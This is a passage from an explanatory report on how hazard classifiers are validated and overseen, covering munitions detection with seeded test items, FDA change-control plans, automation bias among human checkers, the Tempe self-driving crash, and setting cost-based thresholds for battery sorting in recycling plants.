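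These trials partly predicted results at the next site. With good sensors and analysis, teams could usually keep the munitions on the dig list, but the amount of digging saved varied a lot. For the older sensor, the first two sites were a poor guide to the third. ITRC describes a sensible remedy, which is to run a pilot study in a small part of the new site. The team buries many seeds there, runs the whole process and then digs up everything. A site can skip the pilot if it has data from a similar site.

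### What seeds leave out

A recovered seed shows that every step worked on that object. The survey detected it, the classifier ranked it high enough, and the diggers dug up the right piece of metal. A waste plant could learn as much by sending dummy batteries down its belt, and airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by showing them test images.

Seeds provide much less evidence about munition types that were not among them. At San Luis Obispo the organisers expected four types of munition, and the crews found three more. The trial showed that a classifier can recognise unexpected munitions, but Andrews and Nelson warn that one relying on library matching may not.

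Objects with the same name can also produce different sensor signals. Some of the 37-millimetre projectiles at Camp Butner had rotating bands, the soft metal rings that grip the gun barrel, and others did not. The advanced sensors gave very different signals for the two versions. If a team had seeded only projectiles with bands, a perfect score would have been weak evidence of performance on those without them. Steel pipe raises a similar doubt, since clean, identical pieces may be easier to classify than munitions that have hit the ground hard and corroded for decades.

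To find unknown types, the programme looks for clusters of objects that share an unfamiliar combination of size and decay. The team then digs up a few to see what they are. This should catch a common new type, but not a single odd munition, because one object doesn't form a cluster.

### Why the estimate of remaining risk failed

After the digging, the people responsible for a site want to know the chance that a munition remains. SERDP-ESTCP reports an attempt to calculate that chance with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. The calculation used the least typical munitions found so far to estimate how unusual an undiscovered one could look.

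At Pole Mountain, a demonstration site in Wyoming, keeping the risk of leaving any munitions in the ground to 1% would have meant digging up about half of the scrap, which would have removed much of the saving. The study found that the least typical munitions were untypical because their inversions had failed, meaning that the software had fitted the wrong properties to them.

Extreme value theory assumes that the worst values come from the same random process as the ordinary ones. A failed inversion is a different kind of event, with a cause an engineer can look for, such as a weak signal or two objects close together. A curve fitted to such failures does not describe natural variation among munitions, and the study concluded that this use of the theory appears misguided. One munition at Camp Beale matched nothing, which was a further warning.

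The better response is to find out why the inversion failed and put similar signals on the dig list. Similarly, if the worst scores for a camera above a belt all come from mornings when the lens was dirty, cleaning the lens will probably remove those scores, but fitting a curve to them will not predict how the camera handles a new type of battery.

The study checked detection more successfully at San Luis Obispo. It tested the survey with synthetic seeds, which exist only in the data, and found that the survey would have detected every 81-millimetre mortar round down to a depth of 77 centimetres. The deepest one the crews found was at 52 centimetres, so detection had a margin for that type.

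### A live clean-up at Fort Ord

Fort Ord Cleanup (2019) reports on a live project at a former army base in California. The survey produced 1,279 signals. The crew dug at 242 of them, including 26 that the analysts could not interpret and 45 that were inconclusive, and left the other 1,037, classified as scrap, in the ground. They dug up 61 seeds (items buried on purpose to test detection) and 85 projectiles from the base's past. Three of the projectiles were unexploded ordnance.

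The team also dug up 25 of the items classified as scrap and found no munitions. This is a very weak check for missed munitions. If two had remained among the 1,037, a random sample of 25 would have included at least one only about 5% of the time. Andrews and Nelson advise against random sampling for this reason.

Such digs are more useful for testing the physical model. Under current rules, the contractor predicts the size or general shape of selected scrap items, then digs them up to check the predictions. Twenty-five correct predictions would be good evidence that the inversion works in this soil, and every hole can add to that evidence, whether or not any munitions remain.

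Fort Ord's survey threshold was based on the weakest signal expected from a 155-millimetre projectile. A much smaller munition might have fallen below it and never reached the classifier. Whether that matters depends on how well the team knew what the army had fired there, which a trial with only large seeds cannot establish, however many are used.

### When one missed seed stops the work

Since 2017 the Defense Department has required accreditation for organisations that do this work on its sites. Its *DoD Advanced Geophysical Classification* lists 16 of them. An applicant must pass an audit of its quality system and a demonstration at a test site in Maryland. The demonstration takes five days, according to A2LA, one of the two accrediting bodies. Organisations must renew their accreditation every two years, and renewal includes an observed test on data from a synthetic site.

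Live projects have two sets of seeds. The contractor's quality-control staff bury one set, and the government buries the other, called validation seeds, without telling the contractor what they are or where they are. Under the acceptance criterion ITRC gives, the survey must detect 100% of the validation seeds.

Department of Defense (2025) rules, signed in August 2025 but still marked as a draft, set out what happens after a failure to detect, classify or recover one. The government first checks whether it made the mistake itself, for example by recording the wrong position. If it did not, the contractor must immediately stop the affected work across the whole project, find the cause and propose a correction. The contractor must also determine whether the same cause affects its other projects, including finished ones, and warn those customers. Work resumes only after the customer approves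 the correction and the department's data-quality group agrees to it.

Contractors must not share information about blind seeds, delete failed checks, or repeat a failed check without correcting the cause until it passes. The accrediting body keeps a database of each contractor's seed failures, which could reveal a pattern that no single project would show.

Stopping after one miss makes sense when a good system should miss almost no seeds, but it would be a nuisance on many sorting lines. Suppose a plant sends five dummy batteries a day past a classifier that misses 1% of them when working normally. The plant would stop about every 20 working days even though nothing had changed. It could instead investigate when the classifier misses at least three seeds in a batch of 50, which takes ten days to collect.

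| True miss rate | Chance that a batch of 50 triggers an investigation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 89% |

This rule would usually reveal a serious fault within one batch. A rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% would probably go unnoticed for months. To notice smaller changes sooner, the plant needs more seeds or some other sign of trouble.

### Wear, drift and unfamiliar items

Sensor wear is the easiest change to watch for, because the crew can measure the same object repeatedly. Munitions crews test the sensor on a serially numbered reference object and drive the sensor over a strip of buried test objects. The Department of Defense requires contractors to track these results and the seed results to spot a trend before a check fails. A sorting plant could put a reference item under its camera or X-ray scanner each morning and compare the images.

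The surroundings can change too. Heavy dew that dries in the first hour of work can alter the soil's signal enough to hide small munitions, so crews regularly measure the empty ground. Operators of a sorting belt might similarly take an image of the empty belt after every change of lighting.

Changes in the waste itself are harder to handle. Munitions do not change while the crew surveys a field, but a recycling plant may receive more disposable vapes this year than last. Even if the miss rate stays the same, more batteries then reach the shredder, and the miss rate may also rise if the new batteries are harder to recognise.

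Operators can watch for drift without knowing what each item is by counting how many items the classifier flags and how many receive borderline scores. If it normally flags 2% of items and suddenly flags 4%, something has changed. But these counts may barely move when a new hazard appears that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Finding such a hazard requires inspections of unflagged items, a second sensor that measures something else, or reports of problems later in the process, such as small fires in the shredder.

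Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who served on the National Academies committee, says the machine needs an outer loop around it, in which people and software detect and characterise novelties, collect new data, retrain the system and validate it again (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). His colleague Jonathan How adds that companies should report near misses as well as accidents. If someone pulls a battery off the belt just before the shredder, for example, that near miss should go into the next training set.

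Until the retraining is finished, the plant also needs a safe way to operate. It could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, send the affected waste to hand sorters, or stop the line. Lowering the threshold will not help much if the model scores the new item close to zero.

### Approving updates in advance

Retraining can fix one kind of miss and create another, so the Defense Department validates munitions software by version and sensors by mode of operation. It accepts software that worked in an earlier demonstration or has produced equivalent or better results. Its list includes UX-Classify, first for a single sensor held still over its target and later, in a newer version, for two sensors. Old recordings make such comparisons fairly cheap, because the new version can rank signals from sites where crews have already dug up everything.

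The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

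In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device that uses AI describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

If clinics were soon going to buy a new camera, the plan for retinal-screening software like IDx-DR could allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on the new camera's images. The test protocol would set the number of patients, keep their images separate from the training data and require, for example, the same minimum sensitivity and specificity as the original trial. The risk assessment should include the possibility that retraining makes the software worse with the old camera, so the protocol would repeat the test on that camera too. If the new version failed either test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

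As in a trial, fixing the pass mark beforehand prevents the team from lowering it if the results are poor. The regulator also has less work, because it reviews the procedure once instead of reviewing every routine update.

A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, and the device generally has to keep its intended use. A manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that detects diabetic damage into a glaucoma test. The manufacturer also still has to monitor the device in use, because a plan alone doesn't show when an update is needed.

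A recycling plant could write a similar plan for its battery classifier, with a limit on missed seeds that would trigger retraining and a fixed test for the new version. The plant would need to replace the test items regularly. If they all dated from 2026, a version released in 2029 could pass and still miss the batteries people were throwing away by then.

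## Do human checkers catch the machine's errors?

A worker beside the belt might catch a new kind of battery when it first arrives, before anyone has retrained the classifier, because people notice things that the machine's sensor does not record. She may smell solvent, remember that the load came from a laboratory clearance, or wonder why a box marked "toys" is so heavy. She can stop the belt while someone identifies the object. If she lets something dangerous through, her employer or a court can ask her why and hold her responsible, which they cannot do with a classifier.

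That is the best case for human oversight, and it mostly concerns what an attentive person can do. An assessor who wants to count the checker as a safeguard also needs to know how often people catch the items the machine gets wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union is making human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

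The supplier must also enable human checkers to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work. An unofficial edition of *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

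The article sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A supplier could probably satisfy the wording on automation bias with training and a clear warning, although awareness of a bias may not remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The division matters on a sorting line because the plant usually decides how fast the belt runs and how long each checker works.

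### Four jobs for a checker

A checker can inspect every item, only the items the machine flags, or a sample of the items it clears. Or she can watch the machine work and intervene when something looks wrong.

Suppose 1,000 hazards arrive, the machine misses 20 of them (2%), and a person working alone misses 10%. She inspects every item, and the line diverts an item if either she or the machine flags it. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she finds 18 of the 20 hazards it missed, and two of the original 1,000 (0.2%) get through.

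A human checker's errors are unlikely to be independent of the machine's. Some hazards, such as a battery sewn into a soft toy, are hard for both to detect, and she may look less carefully at an item because the machine has cleared it. If she misses half of the 20 hazards that the machine cleared, ten get through, or 1%.

| Arrangement | Hazards that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 |
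| Person alone | 100 |
| Person checks every item, with independent errors | 2 |
| Person checks every item, but misses half of what the machine cleared | 10 |
| Person checks only flagged items and can clear them | 118 |
| Person checks a 5% sample of cleared items and never errs | 19 |

Even in the fourth row, the checker halves the number of misses, but a safety case that assumed independence would overstate the reduction as tenfold.

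Checking only flagged items is the worst arrangement in the table. Like a gamma detector that measures only flagged waste, the checker never sees the 20 hazards that the machine cleared. If she wrongly clears 10% of the 980 that it flagged, another 98 get through. In practice she would probably miss fewer, because the machine draws her attention to each flagged item.

Inspecting a sample of the cleared items reveals some of the machine's misses, though slowly. Suppose the machine clears 10,000 items, ten of them hazardous, and a reviewer inspects a random 5%. Each hazard has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so even a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none. If the reviewer misses half of the hazards in the sample, that chance rises to 78%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a perfect reviewer would have to inspect about 26% of the items.

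If the same thing happens every day, a perfect reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard within six days. By then 60 hazards have got past the machine, and the reviewer has found, on average, three of them. Sampling can therefore reveal that a plant's classifier has a problem, but it provides almost no protection against an individual hazard. The weld-inspection proposal in the British nuclear sandbox relies on sampling for images that the software doesn't flag.

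The table has no row for people who watch the machine and intervene, because their miss rate depends on whether they are looking and how many seconds they have to respond.

### Why people overlook rare things

A good classifier makes the checker's job harder by removing most of the hazards she would otherwise see. In the earlier example of a sorting line with ten hazards among 10,000 items a day, the classifier leaves about one hazard in every 98,000 cleared items. A checker who inspected every cleared item would come across one hazard every ten days.

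People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people distinguish targets from other objects about as well when targets are rare, but demand more evidence before they report one, which in classifier terms is a change in operating point. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, and was not reliably smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices.

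The true average may be smaller, because the smaller studies in the collection tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Most of the experiments also used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so they provide little direct evidence about one hazard in 98,000. However, the shift grew with the difference in prevalence, so there is no reason to expect people to do better when hazards are even rarer.

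The same mechanism can work in the other direction. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their decision threshold when software gives them a reading list with more cancers than usual. A checker who sees only flagged items may likewise call items hazardous more readily than she did in a test on ordinary waste.

Wandering attention may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the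 analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

This surprised the researchers, and it would change which remedies are worth trying, since a bored person needs different help from an overcautious one. But the experiment relied on participants' own reports, and nobody can randomly assign people to daydream. The statistical results fit the explanation that wandering minds caused the misses, but they don't establish it.

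### Baggage screeners with a machine's advice

Airport screeners decide within seconds whether an X-ray image shows a harmless bag or one that needs a further search. In recent years, software has helped them by indicating possible explosives in cabin bags, and airports have been testing similar software for guns and knives. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found only a few studies of how screeners use automation as an aid in this task.

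According to *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, one theory of visual search predicts that people will stop searching a bag without a target sooner when a machine's recommendation is available. This would save time on the many harmless bags. But if screeners also stop early when the software has wrongly cleared a bag, they will spend less time searching the bags where the airport relies on them to catch the mistake.

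### Pharmacists checking pills

Pharmacists do a similar job when they check that the pills in a vial match the prescription. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 pharmacists on simulated checks. Each compared a photograph of a filled vial with a reference image 200 times, half the time with advice from a neural network. Fifteen pharmacists saw only whether the network rated the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line as matching. The other 15 also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its advice.

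The network was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough wrong advice. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Situation | No advice | Match or mismatch only | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
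| Right pill, AI advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities protects pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. The evidence is slight, because each pharmacist received such advice only twice. Of the 30 decisions in each group, 25 were correct with probabilities and 23 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The bottom row is based on eight times as many decisions and is better evidence that wrong advice misleads pharmacists, though the images used without advice were different.

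The advice still helped overall. With the first two rows combined in the proportions used, pharmacists caught about 91% of the wrong pills with the simpler advice and 95% with probabilities, compared with 81% without advice.

About four in five of the wrong pills that pharmacists accepted with the simpler advice were ones that the AI had correctly flagged for rejection. The pharmacists may have had good reason to doubt the AI, since 16 of its 38 warnings were false. Still, the figures show that a person who makes the final decision can overrule the machine when it is right. A pharmacy could reduce this risk by requiring a second person's approval before accepting any pill that the machine rejects.

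About a quarter of the vials in the experiment contained the wrong pill. Dispensing errors occur in about 1.5% of prescriptions in American pharmacies, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make real checks harder than those in the experiment.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did far more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

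| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows how strongly a believable suggestion can influence an expert. If checkers at a plant behaved like the least experienced group, they would miss about 80% of the hazards that the machine cleared. However, a wrong rating on this scale isn't necessarily a missed cancer, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of images. The experiment also doesn't measure the net effect of such software, which was favourable in the Swedish screening trial.

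Findings from other specialties are similar. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. If that is typical, the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires will not be enough on its own.

The pharmacists may have resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists because they could compare the pill in the vial with a picture of the right one on the screen, whereas a radiologist has no picture of the correct answer. A sorting plant could give its checkers a similar reference, such as the expected weight for an item's type to compare with its measured weight.

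### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the employee.

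| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect an object |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the woman in view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the software does not brake hard because braking can no longer prevent the crash |
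| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid needless emergency stops and to let the operator take over. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

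The design therefore depended on the operator. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to the investigators, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, but this operator had about one second.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision and doing too little about operators' complacency, and found the state's oversight insufficient. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. Its cameras could have shown operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

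The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Long experience of a machine working well makes people stop watching it. The NTSB cites research that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. An employer can discipline an operator for watching television at work, but it should expect the next operator's attention to drift too.

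### Test images in the stream

Many airports try to keep screeners alert with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners then see threats more often and get feedback they almost never get from real threats, and that the airport can measure their performance.

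Laboratory evidence supports the idea, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that appeared in a small share of displays. The researchers then added displays that always contained a target and told participants afterwards where it was. In one experiment with 32 people, detection of ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

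The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. In another experiment, 67 participants looked for both a T and an O, but the test displays contained only one of the two letters. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes like the tested letter without making them examine more of the display, which may explain the result. An airport that projected only images of guns might therefore improve detection of guns but not of other threats.

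The number of test images needed is also a practical problem. In the first experiment, adding 50 test images to 250 ordinary displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. On the sorting line with one hazard in 98,000 cleared items, raising the share to just 1% would take about 100 test images a day.

Test items can also measure the share of the machine's misses that the checker catches, which the arithmetic depends on. The plant should score her only on the dummy batteries that the classifier missed, because when she removes one that it flagged, she may only be following the flag. If she misses 50 out of 100 of the unflagged dummies, the safety case should assume that she misses about half of the hazardous items that the machine wrongly clears, however well she does on the flagged ones.

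Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, probably because almost every message confirmed that nothing was there. A plant can avoid this by giving feedback only on test items. Becker and colleagues limited feedback in this way, and a further experiment suggested that the test items helped by making targets seem more common rather than through the feedback itself.

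### A first reading without the machine

A checker who records her own decision before seeing the machine's cannot copy it. If the line then diverts every item that either of them flags, her correct warning still counts when the machine is wrong. This removes automation bias, but not the errors that both make because an item is hard to see. She must also inspect every item, so the machine saves much less labour than intended.

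When people can change their answer after seeing the AI's advice, the evidence is mixed on whether deciding first makes them more accurate. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making a first decision. Veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, because those who had already decided rarely revised their answer.

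Kim and colleagues studied 50 pharmacists and measured their trust in an AI's advice, not their accuracy. In one version, the AI gave advice only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. When it wrongly challenged a correct decision, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the same kind of wrong advice had been visible from the start. The difference is small, but a checker who has lost trust after repeated wrong challenges may ignore a correct one.

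*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that radiology residents who read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI changed their ratings for different reasons. Sometimes the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. A plant could ask its checkers to give a reason whenever they withdraw a warning, and not accept "the machine cleared it" as sufficient.

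### Shorter shifts and more time

After the Tempe crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also brought back the second employee in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed the second employee and the cameras as a start.

The four-hour limit is reasonable, since attention fades during repetitive work, but it would not have prevented this crash. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The crash is also not evidence that four hours is the right limit. A plant could set its own limit by measuring the share of test items its checkers catch in each hour of a shift and ending the shift before that share drops.

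Giving checkers more time does not reliably prevent the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering failed to eliminate it, while Caruso and colleagues cite another in which a delay helped. Time matters more when the checker and the machine disagree. Pharmacists with the simpler advice took 6.3 seconds on average when the AI correctly rejected a pill and 9.3 seconds when it wrongly rejected one. A conveyor belt timed for the average check would therefore rush checkers on the difficult ones.

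A person who watches and intervenes needs enough time to notice the danger, react and stop the machine. Suppose a worker takes 1.5 seconds to recognise a gas can and another second to press the stop button, and the belt takes half a second to halt. At half a metre a second, the can travels 1.5 metres in that time, so she must be able to see it at least that far from the compactor. A robot arm moving at one metre a second would reach a colleague half a metre away in half a second. That is too little time for her to stop it, however alert she is, so the arm needs an automatic stop.

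Where the work allows it, the plant can remove the deadline by holding each item until a checker approves it. A vial of pills, for example, stays on the counter until the pharmacist approves it, so if her attention wanders, the patient waits longer. The same lapse lets the hazard through on a belt that keeps moving unless someone stops it.

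## Who decides how many misses are acceptable?

A pharmacy can hold every vial until a pharmacist approves it, but a waste plant that held every item would barely run. Someone therefore has to decide how suspicious an item must look before the machine removes it. Test data alone cannot determine this threshold, because it also depends on how bad it is to miss a hazardous item compared with removing a safe one.

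### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that an item is hazardous, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Letting the item through has an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_f. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the machine should stop any item whose probability of being hazardous is above a threshold of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. It should then stop even an item that is 99.98% likely to be harmless. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. That is a common default in classification software, and a team that never changes it is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

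The same comparison can be made with error counts. The table again uses the line that sorts 10,000 items a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous. The first two rows are the settings compared earlier, and the third is a still lower threshold with invented error rates.

| Hazards caught | Harmless items flagged | Misses a year | False alarms a year | Extra false alarms per further miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
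| 99% | 2% | about 36 | 73,000 | |
| 99.9% | 10% | about 4 | 365,000 | 8,900 |
| 99.99% | 13% | about 0.4 | 474,000 | 33,300 |

The middle setting is best if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were only 5,000 times as bad, the first setting would be best.

The formula assumes that stopping a hazard removes all the danger, but it does not always do so. Cisek, whose company sells X-ray equipment for finding batteries, told Resource Recycling (2024), "Once you start sorting things, you risk damaging a battery." C_m should therefore include only the harm that stopping the item prevents. If diverting a battery prevents half the expected harm, the threshold doubles to about 0.0002.

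### Probabilities and the price of an injury

A threshold of 0.0001 makes sense only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 of the items it scores at 0.0001 are hazardous. Checking this takes a lot of work. Testers who opened 100,000 such items would expect to find ten hazards, but the count could range from about 4 to 17 by chance.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Developers often train on a much higher proportion of hazards than the belt carries, because otherwise there would be too few examples to learn from. If half the training images show a battery but only 1 item in 1,000 on the belt is one, the odds implied by each score are 999 times too high. A score of 0.09 then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.0001. A plant that set its threshold at an uncorrected score of 0.0001 would stop far more items than it intended.

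The other input is the monetary value assigned to an injury. In the unfenced robot cell, one miss in ten led to a serious injury. Suppose a needless stop costs €5. If an analyst values a serious injury at €500,000, a miss costs €50,000 on average and the threshold is about 0.0001. At €5 million per injury, the threshold falls to about 0.00001.

Governments publish monetary values for preventing a death. British departments use roughly £2 million, and the US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million. These figures are based mainly on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. For the same machine, an analyst who used the American value would set a threshold several times lower than one who used the British value.

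### Lithium batteries on the sorting belt

Sorting plants receive many lithium-ion batteries in ordinary rubbish. Fraunhofer's *Sensor-based waste sorting reduces number of battery fires in recycling plants* cites a study by the German waste industry's association, which counted more than 10,000 fires a year in sorting plants. Lithium-ion batteries cause around 80% of them, and the study puts the damage at about €1 billion a year, or roughly €100,000 per fire. Vision Systems Design's *Lion Vision Develops Battery Detection System* (2025) reports that the British industry's association attributes about 48% of waste fires to these batteries, at a cost of some £158 million a year. Both trade associations have an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

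Turning these figures into a threshold requires the chance that a missed battery starts a fire. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, which is a guess, each miss costs €100 on average. When an air jet blows a harmless piece of plastic off the belt, the plant loses perhaps a cent's worth of material, so the threshold is about 0.0001. If a worker has to pick the plastic out, which costs ten cents, the threshold rises to about 0.001. The acceptable risk per item therefore depends partly on how much it costs to reject one.

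Deaths hardly affect this calculation. If one fire in 1,000 killed someone, and the analyst valued the death at €2 million, the cost of a miss would rise only from €100 to €102. Almost all of the €100 is property damage, so the plant's fire losses lower the threshold much more than the danger to its workers does. In the robot cell, by contrast, injury accounts for nearly all of the cost of a miss.

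In 2024, the software company Lion Vision installed a camera system to detect batteries at an electronics recycling plant in Sittingbourne, England. One of the company's engineers told Vision Systems Design that it achieves "around a 95% accurate detection rate". The article does not explain how the company measured this or give a false-positive rate, although the engineer calls false positives the main difficulty. Batteries make up less than 1% of what passes the cameras, and small bits of plastic can look exactly like them from above.

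If the belt carries 100,000 objects a day and 500 are batteries, a system with 95% detection misses 25 batteries a day. If it also flags 1% of the harmless objects, workers receive 995 false alerts and 475 correct ones. The workers see the alerts on a dashboard and pull the batteries out by hand, so the number of alerts they can handle probably limits how low the threshold can go.

On such a belt, the average object has a 0.5% chance of being a battery, 50 times the threshold of 0.01%. Without a classifier, the rule would stop every object, much as the policy at Oldbury treats all mixed waste as intermediate-level. The classifier is then used to decide which objects can pass. The formula also becomes less reliable, because it assumes that a false alarm costs one cent, which is true only when false alarms are rare. If half the belt ends up in the reject bin, each false alarm costs more because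 someone has to sort the bin.

Both cameras come after the machine that breaks devices open, because most batteries are hidden inside a casing until then, so they cannot prevent that machine from crushing batteries, which it sometimes does. The second camera counts the batteries that workers failed to remove. But it feeds the same software, which will probably neither flag nor count a kind of battery that it cannot recognise. The developers also retrain the model on detections that workers have confirmed or rejected. This should reduce false alarms, but it cannot train the model on batteries that nobody noticed.

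X-rays can find a battery inside a toothbrush before anything crushes it. In Germany, the waste company Lobbe and Fraunhofer have built an X-ray sorter called DangerSort, which removes batteries, e-cigarettes and phones from packaging waste. It was still in trial operation in May 2026, when Bergmeier (2026), in *AI-powered X-ray sorting detects contaminants in yellow waste*, reported the company's claim of a high detection rate, without a number. An Austrian project described by the research funding agency FFG aims to detect more than 95% of batteries in a pilot plant. Neither account gives both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which are needed to choose an operating point.

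### Who pays for each error

The operator pays for most false alarms through lost material, wages and stoppages. False alarms also affect line workers, who may have to reach into moving waste an extra time for each one. Misses affect more people. A fire caused by a miss destroys the operator's equipment and raises its insurance premium, but it can also injure workers and firefighters, send smoke over nearby homes and increase what households pay for waste collection.

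An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high. If it bears €40 of the €100 that a missed battery costs, it will set the threshold at 0.00025 instead of 0.0001. The manufacturer's incentives are different again, because customers notice false alarms every day, whereas a fire may come months later and be hard to trace to one missed battery.

### Four ways to strike the balance

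Cost-benefit analysis means adding up everyone's losses, including the neighbours', and choosing the setting with the lowest total. It helps a plant spend money where it prevents the most harm. If a heat camera over the reject bin would prevent an injury for a tenth of what it would cost to prevent one by lowering the threshold, the plant should buy the camera first.

The main objection is that adding up costs hides who bears them. A saving of two cents on each of a million packages comes to €20,000. If a death is valued at €2 million, a 1 in 200 chance of killing one particular worker counts as a cost of €10,000. The trade would pass the analysis, although few people would call it fair to the worker.

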